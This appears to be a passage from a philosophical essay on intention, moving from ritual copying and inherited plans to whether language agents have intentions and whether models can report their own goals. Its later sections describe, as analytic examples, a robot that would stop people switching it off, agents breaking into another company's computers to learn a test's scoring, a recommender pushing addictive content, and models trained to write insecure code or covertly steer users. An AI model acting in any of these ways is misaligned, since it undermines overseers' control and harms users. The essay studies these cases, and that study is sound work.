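Laidlaw and Humphrey call ritual action "non-intentional", but they don't deny that the woman knows what she is doing and lifts the lamp on purpose, rather than in a trance or by accident. They also accept that she wouldn't be performing the rite if she had wandered in by mistake or was only playing along. So she has to intend to perform the lamp-worship, but she needn't have any particular purpose in performing it, or know of one.

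A worshipper may well give a ritual act a meaning of her own. Some Jains learn a set meaning for each act and try to have it in mind as they perform it, which Laidlaw and Humphrey call "meaning to mean". Others respond to the physical side of the rite without putting anything into words. Laidlaw and Humphrey think such meanings are responses to a ritual, and that they vary widely and are sometimes missing. Frits Staal, who studied Brahmanical rites, went further and called ritual "pure activity, without meaning or goal". If he is right, a worshipper who can't say what the act is for isn't ignorant of its purpose, because it has none. She may still have a motive for going to the temple, such as pleasing her mother, and she could be mistaken about that as she could about any other motive.

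Laidlaw and Humphrey suggest that people think of ritual acts somewhat as they think of animal species. Even young children understand that surgery can't turn a badger into a skunk, because they assume that something they can't see makes it a badger. Similarly, a worshipper may think of the lamp-worship as something that existed long before her and that she has to get right. This suggestion makes it less puzzling that she can intend to perform the rite without knowing what makes it that rite, just as people can ask a jeweller for gold without knowing what makes it gold.

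### How people decide what to copy

A learner often can't tell from an action alone whether to look for a practical purpose. Someone who lights a candle may be looking for a lost key in the dark or mourning a death. In *Stick to the script*, Herrmann, Legare and colleagues (2013) propose that people take one of two attitudes to such actions. In the *instrumental stance*, they assume that the action works by a physical process that is knowable in principle, even if they don't know it themselves. In the *ritual stance*, they assume that the reason for the action is a social convention, and don't expect a physical explanation.

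The apprentice takes the instrumental stance towards the dough. She assumes the overnight rest does something. If she took the ritual stance, she would leave the dough overnight because that is how bakers do it, and she wouldn't wonder what the rest does for the bread.

Herrmann and colleagues tried to induce each stance in 259 children aged three to six. The children watched videos of people using a mallet and a pegboard. Before each video, an experimenter told some of them, "She always does it this way," and told the others, "She gets pegs up." The children who heard about the usual way copied an average of 3.71 out of six details, and the others copied 3.10. The number of people in the video had a larger effect. Children who watched one person copied 2.48 details, while those who watched two people doing the same thing at the same time copied nearly 4. Afterwards, some children who had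 copied gave reasons such as "Because I have to do what she does." Some who hadn't copied said they could do it any way they wanted.

The wording made a reliable difference only when the children had watched a single person, perhaps because two people acting in unison already seem to be following a convention. Herrmann and colleagues also say that there is no sharp boundary between the two stances. A child might think both that tapping is the custom and that it probably helps.

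In *Tradition and invention*, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse (2022) base their bifocal stance theory of cultural change on this distinction. They argue that traditions and inventions exist side by side because people can switch between the two stances. The stance people take affects how closely they copy, and so whether a practice stays the same or changes as it spreads. They contrast their theory with accounts in which faithful copying is only a by-product of how people learn useful skills.

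If they are right, a person's stance affects what she intends and what would count as an improvement, as well as how exactly she copies. A baker who found that an hour in a warm room worked as well for the dough as a night on the shelf would be glad to save the time. A priest who learned that an electric switch would light the altar faster than a taper would probably see no reason to install one. A learner who takes the wrong stance may therefore keep a wasteful step for years, or spoil a ceremony by making it more efficient.

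### Doing as one is told

People don't have to guess what someone intends if that person tells them what to do. Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, imagines that a colleague phones and asks him to find a document in their shared office. He doesn't know where it is, so she tells him to check the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, and then her desk, where he finds it. She then asks him to scan it and email it to her, and he does.

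Story thinks that when his colleague tells him to check the bookshelf, she is communicating an intention she has formed *for him*, and he typically adopts it without considering for himself whether to do so. According to Story, most philosophers who have written about orders and requests think of them as tools for giving people reasons, which would make the colleague's request something for him to take into account when he decides what to do. Story thinks this misses what usually happens. His view builds on the philosopher Abraham Roth's idea that one person can act directly on another's intention. This requires that people can intend what others will do, as Núñez thinks they can.

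A defender of the usual view could reply that Story did decide for himself when he agreed to help. After that, each instruction only told him how to carry out his decision, as a recipe does. This fits the example about as well as Story's account. His account has more of an advantage when there was no earlier decision. If a stranger on a train says "Hold this a second" and holds out a bag, many people will take it before thinking about whether to. They could still give it back if it seemed dangerous, so they have the ability to decide but haven't used it yet.

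Story draws the bolder conclusion that the colleague's agency and his own have become intertwined, with no sharp line between what she is up to and what he is up to. This doesn't seem to follow, because he can adopt her intention and still be the one who keeps it or gives it up. If he heard that she had lost her job that morning and had no right to the document, he might stop searching even though she still wanted him to continue.

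He can carry out her instructions without knowing what she wants the document for. She might need it for a tax return or want it to embarrass a rival. But he knows that she wants the document, which is enough for him to deal with small obstacles. If her desk is locked, he can ask where the key is or try the window sill. If she had told him only to open the third drawer and read out whatever was on top, he would have been stuck when he found the drawer empty.

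Story also applies his idea to small children, who take part in joint activities before they understand much about other people's minds. He argues that they can do this by adopting intentions that a more competent partner communicates to them. For example, a toddler whose father says "Let's put the bricks in the box" can intend to put them there without knowing that he wants to vacuum. If Story is right, people can adopt an intention well before they can work out what it is for.

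### Reasons that didn't come along

People also take over intentions from their own past. Two years ago, Ruth decided never to use a certain plumber again. She remembers the decision and still calls someone else whenever a tap leaks, but she has forgotten why she made it.

Ruth can reasonably stick to her decision. Intentions normally resist reconsideration, and she has good reason to think that she knew something then that she doesn't know now. She is rather like the apprentice, except that she trusts her earlier self, whose tastes and interests were presumably much like her own. If someone asks why she doesn't call the plumber, she can truthfully say that she decided not to, but she no longer knows why she made that decision.

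This matters only when something changes. Suppose the plumber retires and his daughter takes over the firm. If Ruth stopped using him because he was rude, she might as well try the daughter, but if she stopped because the firm padded its bills, she shouldn't. She can't tell which reason applies, and she can't ask the person who knew. A note that read "overcharged me for the boiler" would have been more useful than one that read "don't use".

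The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a stranger way of inheriting an intention, in which each half of a person's brain goes into a new body and two people wake up with her memories and character. It is hard to see how she could be both of them, and there is no more reason to think she is one than the other. So if people can intend only their own actions, she can't intend what the two of them will do. Parfit said she could still have *quasi-intentions*, which are like intentions except that the person who carries one out need not be the person who formed it.

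Suppose Ruth is about to divide into two people, and quasi-intends that one will sell her flat and the other will move abroad. The first wakes up already settled on selling. Nobody has given her an order, and she hasn't copied anyone. She had no chance to reject the intention before it became hers, although she can still reconsider it.

Normally the one who is selling would inherit Ruth's reasons too. But suppose only the one who is moving abroad remembers them. If the first buyer makes a low offer, the one who is selling won't know whether to accept, because she doesn't know whether Ruth wanted to raise money or just to be rid of the place. She is in the same position as Ruth was with the plumber, whether or not she is the same person as Ruth. Unlike Ruth, though, she can ask someone who remembers the reason.

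### The cook and the small pan

Anna, Ben and Clara learned to roast beef from their father, who always cut both ends off the joint because his pan was small. Anna knows the reason because she once asked him, but Ben and Clara don't. All three now have pans big enough for a whole joint.

Anna roasts her joint of meat whole, while Ben cuts the ends off his first. Clara is about to cut the ends off hers when she wonders what purpose that serves. She phones her father, then roasts hers whole too.

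Ben knows he is cutting the ends off, and he is doing it intentionally. If someone asked him why, he would say this is how you roast beef. He treats the cut as a necessary means and plans around it, buying a larger joint to allow for what he will cut off and starting ten minutes earlier. Someone who watched only what he does in his own kitchen might think he had a good reason for all this.

The next week they all cook at a friend's house, where the only pan is even smaller than their father's. Anna cuts off as much as she has to, or halves the joint and roasts the pieces side by side. Clara can now do the same. Ben cuts off the usual amount, but the joint still doesn't fit. He will surely trim it further, since he can see that it has to go in the pan. But he may think of this as an addition to the cut the recipe calls for, and go back to his usual cut at home.

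Ben also doesn't know which details of the cut matter. He may cut exactly as much as his father did, and from both ends, when cutting it all from one end would have worked just as well. If the butcher offers him a shorter joint with the ends already off, he can't tell whether he still needs to cut it. Anna can answer all these questions from the one fact she knows.

Even so, Ben has a sensible reason to copy his father. Suppose the ends are worth £1, a ruined roast would cost him £30, and he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the cut does something important. Skipping the cut would save £1 but lose him £3 on average, so for a single Sunday dinner he does better to copy. The apprentice would likewise be making a mistake if she stopped leaving the dough overnight just because she didn't know why it was done, and the chimpanzees with the opaque box had the same sort of reason to copy everything.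 But if Ben roasts a joint every Sunday, he wastes about £50 a year, which he could avoid with a phone call.

Asking doesn't always work. Their father might have said that he cut the ends off because his own mother did, and that he had never thought about it. If she was the one with the small pan and she has died, nobody knows the purpose now. Clara could still roast one joint whole and learn that she could safely drop the step, but not why anyone had started it.

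If Clara tells Ben about the pan, his reaction may show what he intended all along. If he was cutting the ends off for whatever reason his father had, he will probably laugh and stop. But he may find that he wants to keep doing it because it reminds him of Sundays at home. Perhaps that was always part of his reason, or he only began to care about it when he learned that cutting the ends off was useless. Before the phone call, he might not have been able to say whether he was trying to make a good roast or to make it the way his father did, because he had never had to choose.

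## Can an artificial agent have intentions?

Nobody doubts that Ben intends to cut the ends off his roast, even though he doesn't know why he does it. But it isn't clear whether an artificial agent intends anything at all.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room gets colder than that. It has a goal in the undemanding sense that its function is to keep the room warm. A language agent is far more complicated. It consists of a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text in response to text, and a program that runs the model. The program repeatedly gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, carries out the actions the model writes down, such as sending an email, and saves the model's plan in a file. Suppose someone asks such an agent to arrange a dinner for thirty people on 12 June.

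### From the thermostat to the dinner

A thermostat is disposed to switch the heating on when the room is cold, but on the simplest dispositional analysis, it intends to do so only if it believes that the room is cold. It is doubtful that a thermostat has such a belief. Even if it does, its disposition is single-track, like Paul's umbrella habit, and it does badly on the tests that distinguished Nadia from Paul. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal. If someone puts a warm lamp beside it, it leaves the heating off even when the rest of the room is cold.

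The dinner agent can do better. It can try another restaurant if the first is full, ask for a different menu if a guest doesn't eat fish, and stop looking if the organiser writes that her assistant has already booked somewhere. An agent that reliably did all this would respond as Nadia does, and its responses would make sense together because they all help to arrange the dinner.

A long task is a harder test, because Núñez's cluster of dispositions includes keeping to a goal over time. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that language models can become less accurate over long conversations. If the agent had drifted into planning a lunch after two hundred emails, we might say that it had a series of short-lived goals but no lasting intention.

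The dinner agent has a plan that anyone can open and read, but under the planning theory that plan matters only if it guides the agent as an intention would. A man can own a detailed itinerary for a tour of Norway and have no intention of going. If the plan is for dinner at Luigi's at seven, the agent should work out how to get the guests there on time and refuse to book the organiser on a train that evening. It also shouldn't restart the search whenever another restaurant advertises a discount.

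We could test this by secretly changing the date in the file to 13 June. If the agent then moves everything to the 13th, the file was controlling what it did. If it keeps arranging a dinner for the 12th, something else was, perhaps the original request.

An agent that always followed the file would resemble Moria, who treats her diary as a set of irrevocable commands. But the model can rewrite the file, for example when Luigi's closes for repairs. If it does this when there is good reason to and otherwise leaves the plan alone, it treats the plan much as Bratman thinks people treat theirs.

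Accounts that tie intention to self-knowledge rule out the thermostat, which represents at most the temperature, not its own future actions. The dinner agent is harder to classify. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler defend a strong form of cognitivism, on which intending to do something is simply believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. The agent might write "Luigi's can't seat thirty, so I will email the hotel", and then email the hotel. If that sentence expresses a belief that the agent reached by reasoning about what to do, then on their view the agent intends to email the hotel.

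The sentence also resembles Anscombe's practical knowledge in that it comes before the email and helps to produce it, so it isn't an observer's report. But it counts as knowledge only if the agent has beliefs, and whether such systems describe themselves accurately is a separate question.

### Persistent goals

Researchers in artificial intelligence were building on Bratman's theory long before language agents existed. The best-known formal version is in Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which defines intention in terms of belief, choice and time. They wanted principles that would serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action.

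Their first step is to define a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write the definition like this, where x is the agent and p is what it wants to be true:

(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (CHOOSE x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p))]

BEL stands for "believes", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", and □ for "always". In words, the agent has chosen that p will be true later and believes that p isn't true now. Before it stops choosing p, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p never will be. This last condition makes the goal a commitment.

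Suppose a robot has the persistent goal that there be a cup of coffee on Helen's desk. If the machine on the second floor is broken, it will try the one on the third. It will still bring the coffee if Helen goes home, because the cup isn't on her desk yet and could be. By the same definition, after the earthquake Schmidt would have to keep his goal of getting to the theatre for as long as he thought he might get there one day. Creel's thesis (2005) cites a more lenient rule from a later textbook, which also lets an agent drop an intention when the original reason for it no longer holds. That rule works only for agents that remember their reasons, and Ruth, in the plumber example, doesn't remember hers.

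The definition handles foreseen side effects better. In this logic, an agent chooses everything that is true in all the futures it has chosen, and it can choose only futures it thinks possible. So when Bratman runs his marathon, he "chooses" that his heirloom sneakers wear down. But wearing them down isn't a persistent goal, because if he found out halfway round that the course was too soft to harm them, he would stop choosing it without believing that they had already worn down or that they never would. Creel and colleagues admit that some of the problem remains, since an agent that could never doubt that running ruins shoes would never have occasion to drop the side effect.

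Cohen and Levesque then define intending to do an action, a:

(INTEND1 x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))

The question mark tests whether something is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". So an agent that intends to do something is committed to having done it *immediately after believing that it was about to do it*.

Because of the clause about belief, an agent can't carry out an intention by accident. If you intend to call a friend this afternoon but dial her number by sitting on your phone, you haven't done what you were committed to doing, because you didn't believe you were about to call her. If a software fault made the dinner agent send the hotel a booking request while it was trying to delete a draft, the agent would not have carried out an intention to send one.

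The same clause rules out some actions that seem intentional. Davidson's man with the carbon paper doesn't believe that he is about to make ten legible copies, so on this definition he hasn't done what he intended, even if all ten come out.

The clause requires less self-knowledge than it may seem to. The agent needs the belief when it acts, so Maria doesn't need it on Monday. The belief is also about the action, not the intention. Creel and colleagues list conditions on belief which imply that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it, but they list no matching condition for choice. An agent that met only these conditions could therefore have an intention without believing that it had one. To carry out the intention, though, it would have to believe at that moment that it was about to act.

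The computer scientist Munindar Singh found several faults in the theory. One is that it doesn't allow an agent to intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Someone who has just rung an alarm believes that she has just rung it, and under the theory nobody can have a persistent goal to bring about what she believes is already the case. Another is that it requires an agent to know every step in advance, because the agent must believe beforehand that it is about to do what it does. The dinner agent can't know which restaurants will reply, so it couldn't intend to arrange the dinner.

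Creel and colleagues fix the first fault by tying each action to an outcome. For example, a lumberjack can intend a second chop because it will make a deeper cut than the first. They fix the second fault by distinguishing weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is only a commitment to do something, while a strong one adds the belief that one is now doing it by a plan that will work. This seems an improvement, because it allows for plans that are still partial. But they also conclude that people should not intend an action for its own sake, only for what it brings about, which doesn't fit the man who drums his fingers for no particular reason.

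Engineers have used Cohen and Levesque's theory in industrial robots and in software for teams of agents. A related approach, which treats belief, desire and intention as three separate basic notions, led to a system that detected faults on the Space Shuttle. These uses don't show that the machines have intentions, because the logic derives an agent's intentions from its beliefs and choices, and programmers decided which parts of these systems to label as beliefs and choices. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes newer designs that keep this structure but use a language model to update the agent's beliefs and select its intentions. It also discusses whether a language model can really believe or desire anything, or only simulates doing so.

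### What if it were going to happen anyway?

A logic of belief is hard to apply to a system that learns from data, because nobody writes down the system's beliefs. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that suits such systems better. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice would not want to water her plants if they were going to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

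This definition covers the intention *with which* an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future. It also complements Anscombe's test, by which Ines can't be baking in order to borrow the van if she accepts that baking won't get her the van. Ward and colleagues would ask whether she would still bake if the neighbour were going to lend it to her anyway. The door-to-door lift was the same kind of test, because it guaranteed that Nadia would stay dry without her umbrella.

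In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. Suppose the insurance pays £10,000 and the garage is worth £4,000 to him. Burning it leaves him £6,000 better off, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him £10,000, so he would have no reason to burn it. But if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, and he would still start the fire. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. Lawyers sometimes count near-certain side effects as intended too, and call this indirect intent. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave it out.

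An agent may also have several reasons for an action, none of them enough by itself. Suppose a woman gives £6 to charity. She values helping people at £5, looking generous to her friends at £4, and the tax deduction at £3. These total £12, so donating leaves her £6 ahead. She also gets a newsletter, which is worth nothing to her.

| What she would get without donating | Value of not donating | As good as donating (£6)? |
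|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | No |
| Helping people | £5 | No |
| Helping people, and the newsletter | £5 | No |
| Looking generous, and the tax deduction | £7 | Yes |
| Helping people, and looking generous | £9 | Yes |

No single benefit passes the test, but any two of the three together do. Ward and colleagues therefore say that an outcome is intended if it belongs to a group of outcomes that passes the test but would fail if any outcome were removed. Each of the three benefits is intended because it belongs to such a pair. The newsletter isn't intended, because any group that passes with it would also pass without it.

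The test works the same way for software. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that scores 1 if a user watches what it shows and 0 if not. Half of users want comedy and half want drama, but all of them will watch addictive content. Showing addictive content therefore scores 1, while always showing comedy scores 0.5 on average. If everyone were going to watch the comedy anyway, showing comedy would also score 1, so the system intends to get people to watch when it shows addictive content. Now suppose that addictive content also makes people sleep badly. If they were going to sleep badly anyway, always showing comedy would still score only 0.5, so the system doesn't intend to make people sleep badly.

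An observer can test what the recommender intends just by changing which outcomes will happen regardless of what it does, then seeing how it acts. The recommender can't answer questions about its intentions, but the test doesn't require it to. This makes the test especially useful for finding intentions that an agent can't or won't report.

But the method has limits. Ward and colleagues give one definition of intention based on what an agent believes and values and another based only on its behaviour. They show that the two agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it would still do what was best for itself if its circumstances changed, and if it changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents often don't meet these conditions. Suppose the organiser tells the dinner agent that her assistant has booked a table, and the agent carries on emailing restaurants.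 It may never have aimed to get the guests a dinner, or it may have overlooked her message.

The case of Larry, who wanted both a haircut and a cream soda, raises a different difficulty. Suppose neither alone would have been worth the trip, but both together were. He would then count as intending both, since each adds to the value of going. But he might never have thought of the cream soda that morning, and might have gone only because he overestimated how badly he needed a haircut. So we can't tell from his values alone which of the two moved him.

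Ward and colleagues also consider Louis, who wants to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle, so a model of his reasons has to treat them as two people. On that model, he didn't intend this death. Applying the definition therefore requires facts about what the agent believes, even if an observer can sometimes work these out from its behaviour.

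A thermostat passes a crude version of the test, because it leaves the heating off if the sun is going to warm the room anyway. One could object that nothing is good or bad for a thermostat, but that assumes what we are trying to find out. A better objection is that the lamp shows the thermostat was responding to its sensor all along and not to the room, which is a reason to vary more than one thing in the test.

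The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and work the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. By the same reasoning, if it stops people from switching it off before it has fetched the coffee, it intends that too. This holds even if nobody gave it the aim of staying switched on and its plan contains no sentence about this.

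### Planning a party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on most theories of what these are. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent in the town starts with a short text describing its job, relationships and goals. Everything it observes goes into a file in plain English. A language model rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for each day. The agent follows the plan but can revise it if something unexpected happens.

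One inhabitant's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The inhabitant went round the town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first consider theories on which beliefs and desires are dispositions. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The best candidate for the agent's desire for a party is the sentence in its file saying that it wants one. The program uses this sentence in a way that disposes the agent to act in ways that would tend to produce a party, given its other sentences about the town. So on Stalnaker's theory, the agent desires a party.

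They then turn to interpretationism, the view that an agent has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. Without the goal of holding a party, little would connect the agent's many conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape. They conclude that the agent has beliefs and desires on this view too.

Some philosophers think that belief and desire also involve dispositions to have conscious experiences. On one such theory, to desire a party is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems there will be one. If language agents aren't conscious, they have no desires in this sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find such theories too demanding. They say someone might act from duty without any pleasure, and we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. The philosopher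 Eric Schwitzgebel treats an agent with the right behaviour but no conscious experience as a borderline case of belief.

The argument about dispositions is persuasive for desire if we accept a dispositional theory of it, but a desire for a party isn't an intention to hold one. To show that the agent had settled on holding its party, we would need to know whether it turned down a dinner invitation for the same evening, and whether it kept to the date without reconsidering each morning. Inviting people and asking them what they want does look like filling in a partial plan, but a strong wish for a party might produce the same behaviour for a day or two.

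One could also object that the language model is only writing a story about someone who wants a party, since the same model could write the part of another inhabitant who hates parties. On this view, the model doesn't intend to have a party, just as an actor who plays a murderer doesn't intend to kill anyone.

This objection has some force in Smallville, where nothing happens outside the simulation, but less for the agent arranging the dinner. An actor who phones a real hotel in character and reserves a room for thirty has still reserved it. If he keeps adjusting what he does until the guests are seated, he is pursuing that result, whatever else he is doing. The intention may then belong to the whole agent, including its files and tools, rather than to the model, which could play many parts.

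### Anthropomorphism and the intentional stance

People are quick to see intentions where there are none. In an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and a circle move around a screen and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire and colleagues discuss one explanation, that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator was much less dangerous for our ancestors than failing to notice a real predator. Language makes the tendency stronger. Users attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, an early chatbot, based on superficial cues.

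Freire and colleagues call the tendency to attribute beliefs and intentions to fluent machines "linguistic pareidolia", after the illusion of seeing faces in clouds. The tendency is natural because human speech normally comes from someone who has beliefs and intentions. They don't claim that every such attribution is wrong. They recommend the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but whose aims and limits depend on human design and use. The term doesn't commit us to saying that the system has intentions like ours.

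These findings are a good reason not to trust the impression a chatbot makes, but they have less bearing on the tests above. ELIZA could make people feel understood, but it couldn't have arranged a dinner by trying another restaurant when the first was full. A system could also pass Ward and colleagues' test without producing any language. An agent's dependence on human design doesn't settle the question either, because Story got the aim of finding the document from a colleague and still intended to find it.

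The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can understand a system by taking what he called the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. When you play chess against a computer, you may know nothing about its program, but you can predict that it will move its queen out of danger because it "wants" to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls Dennett's view instrumentalist. On that reading, attributing mental states is appropriate whenever it leads to successful predictions.

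Both sides of the debate use Dennett's view. A sceptic can say that the stance is merely useful and that an agent's "intention" to arrange a dinner is a convenient fiction. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett as saying that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He thought there was no further fact about belief that the prediction might get wrong.

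If successful prediction were enough for having beliefs and desires, a thermostat would have them, since we can predict it very well by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that interpretationists such as Dennett avoid this by requiring that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system explain it *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The thermostat fails this test because describing it as a switch that responds to temperature explains it just as well. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Creel quotes, proposed a similar standard. He held that ascribing intentions to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine.

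The dinner agent meets that standard more easily. A hotel manager who wants to know whether the agent is likely to cancel would learn a good deal from "It intends to hold the dinner on the 12th, and it needs a room for thirty", and nothing from a complete description of the calculations inside its language model, which would run to billions of numbers.

Many philosophers require more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most defenders of the standard theory of action are realists, who hold that an agent has an intention only if it has the right internal states, with the right content. Suppose someone built a machine that arranged dinners by looking up its situation in a list of every possible situation, each with the right response beside it. It would behave exactly like an agent with a plan. By Dennett's test, it would apparently have intentions, but a realist could deny that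 it had any, since nothing inside it represented the dinner as something to bring about. The two sides may therefore agree on everything an agent would do and still disagree about whether it intends anything.

### Measuring goal-directedness

The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a system's behaviour from its internal representations and from the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Researchers trying to measure whether language models pursue goals have recently begun to study all three.

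A model may fail a task because it lacks the necessary capabilities or because it doesn't use the capabilities it has, so its completion rate alone doesn't show how goal-directed it is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these causes by also testing models on the parts of each task, to find out what they are capable of. The tasks required gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out a plan. The paper defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities in the full task.

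For example, suppose a model has to find the tallest of several blocks using an unreliable ruler. When asked for the height of just one block, it measures the block many times, takes the average, and is right 90% of the time. In the full task, it measures each block only once and finds the tallest 50% of the time, although its measuring skills are good enough to succeed 80% of the time. A weaker model that finds the tallest block only 40% of the time could still be more goal-directed, if 40% was the best it could do.

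We also judge how much a student cares about an exam partly by how hard he works compared with what he is able to do. But a shortfall needn't come from a lack of motivation. Someone may be able to juggle and to ride a unicycle but not to do both together, however much she wants to. Likewise, a model may measure well when that is its only task but lose track of its measurements in a longer one, and someone using the test could mistake this for unwillingness.

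The score is also valid only if the researchers know which goal to measure. A model that stopped after one measurement might have been efficiently pursuing a different goal, such as giving a quick answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Like many studies, it compares an agent's actions with the best possible way of reaching an assumed goal. It also changes the agent's surroundings in controlled ways, much as an observer of Paul and Nadia would move the umbrella, and gives the agent tasks with several goals, some of them means to others.

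They then combined these tests with probing, which checks whether a model's internal activity contains information about something. For example, if a probe could predict an agent's destination from this activity before the agent moved, that would be some evidence that the agent represented its destination. This comes closer to what a realist asks for. But an agent can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior, just as the man with the Norwegian itinerary has information about Norway at home that plays no part in what he does.

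A better test is to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes with it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments of this kind, in which researchers altered a model's internal states and checked whether the text it then produced fitted a particular sub-goal. Another language model judged the fit, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. If altering such a state reliably makes a model pursue a different sub-goal, the state seems to guide what the model does. This would meet two of the conditions that make a goal more than a function, since the model would represent the outcome and the representation would guide its behaviour.

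It still wouldn't show that the model was settled on the outcome. Bratman's player represents each of his two targets, and these representations guide his hands, but he intends to hit neither. To find an intention in Bratman's sense, researchers would have to offer the model a tempting alternative, or a conflicting second task, and see whether it treated the matter as settled. A high score for goal-directedness isn't enough, because a model could put all its abilities into one task and drop it as soon as another came along.

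When something goes wrong, people may also want to know an artificial agent's motive. Suppose some agents break into another company's computers during a test, and investigators conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a way to check this conclusion. If agents of the same kind stopped breaking in once they had an accurate description of the scoring, that would support it. If they continued until someone gave them the answers, that would suggest they wanted the answers.

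## Can an AI system have a goal it cannot report?

Investigators who want to know why some AI agents broke into another company's computers could also ask the agents. A language model will usually give an answer, but the answer may be wrong, as the shoppers' explanations for their choice of stockings were.

An AI system could fail to report a goal in the same three ways as a person. Suppose the agent that arranges dinners keeps steering its bookings towards one chain of hotels. It might deny that it favours anything, report that it favours something but be unable to say what, or say that it favours the chain but be wrong about why. This leaves open whether the agent *intends* to favour the chain, because a system could have a goal it fails to report without having an intention.

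### Two ways to misread an answer

Suppose the agent says it is trying to find the best dinner for the guests. This may be true, but the agent may also be repeating what AI assistants say in the text the model learned from. A new shop assistant who tells customers "I'm here to help" because it is in the staff handbook may really want to help, but he would have said it even if he didn't. So even a true report is no evidence of self-knowledge if the agent is only repeating what it learned to say.

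A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" may be right only because it learned the sentence. To rule out such cases, Lindsey (2026) proposes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model's description of an internal state must depend causally on that state, so that the description would change if the state did.

Now suppose the agent denies favouring the hotel chain. It may have no access to the preference, or its training may have taught it to say no. A bank clerk whose employer has forbidden him to discuss a merger will say he knows nothing about one, even though he does. So before we conclude that a model can't report a goal, we need some reason to think it would report the goal if it could.

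### Tendencies that the training never described

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models can describe tendencies they picked up in training, although the training examples contained no descriptions of those tendencies or questions about them. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the Betley team's experiments on models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned the models, which means they trained them further on new examples.

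One model learned to make risky choices, such as taking an even chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. The researchers then asked it about this tendency, for example whether it preferred risk or safety. Another model learned to write insecure code, and they asked it how secure its code was. In the third experiment, which comes closest to giving a model a goal, the model learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a particular word, without using the word itself or revealing its aim. The researchers asked it which word it was trying to get the user to say, for example by having it pick from a list of ten or give a dictionary definition.

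| What the model had learned to do | Answers that described it correctly |
|---|---|
| Make risky choices | 100% |
| Write insecure code | 82% |
| Get the user to say "ring" | 72% |
| Get the user to say "spring" | 68% |

A model that guessed would often be right about risk or safety, but it would pick "ring" from ten words only about one time in ten. So these models seem to know something about what they learned to do.

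It is less clear that they know it by anything like introspection. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same answers without fine-tuning by adding a steering vector, a single fixed pattern of numbers, to a model's internal activity. The training may therefore have done little more than give the model a constant push towards risk. The same push could make it choose risky lotteries and say "risk" when offered the words "risk" and "safety". When the researchers used the vector for risky choices on questions about code, or the vector for code on questions about risk, only 10% to 22% of the answers were correct, so the model hadn't acquired a general ability to describe itself.

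An answer produced by such a push would meet Lindsey's causal condition, because changing the tendency would change the answer. But he also requires the model to register the state as its own before reporting it. He imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model could begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation, without first registering the state.

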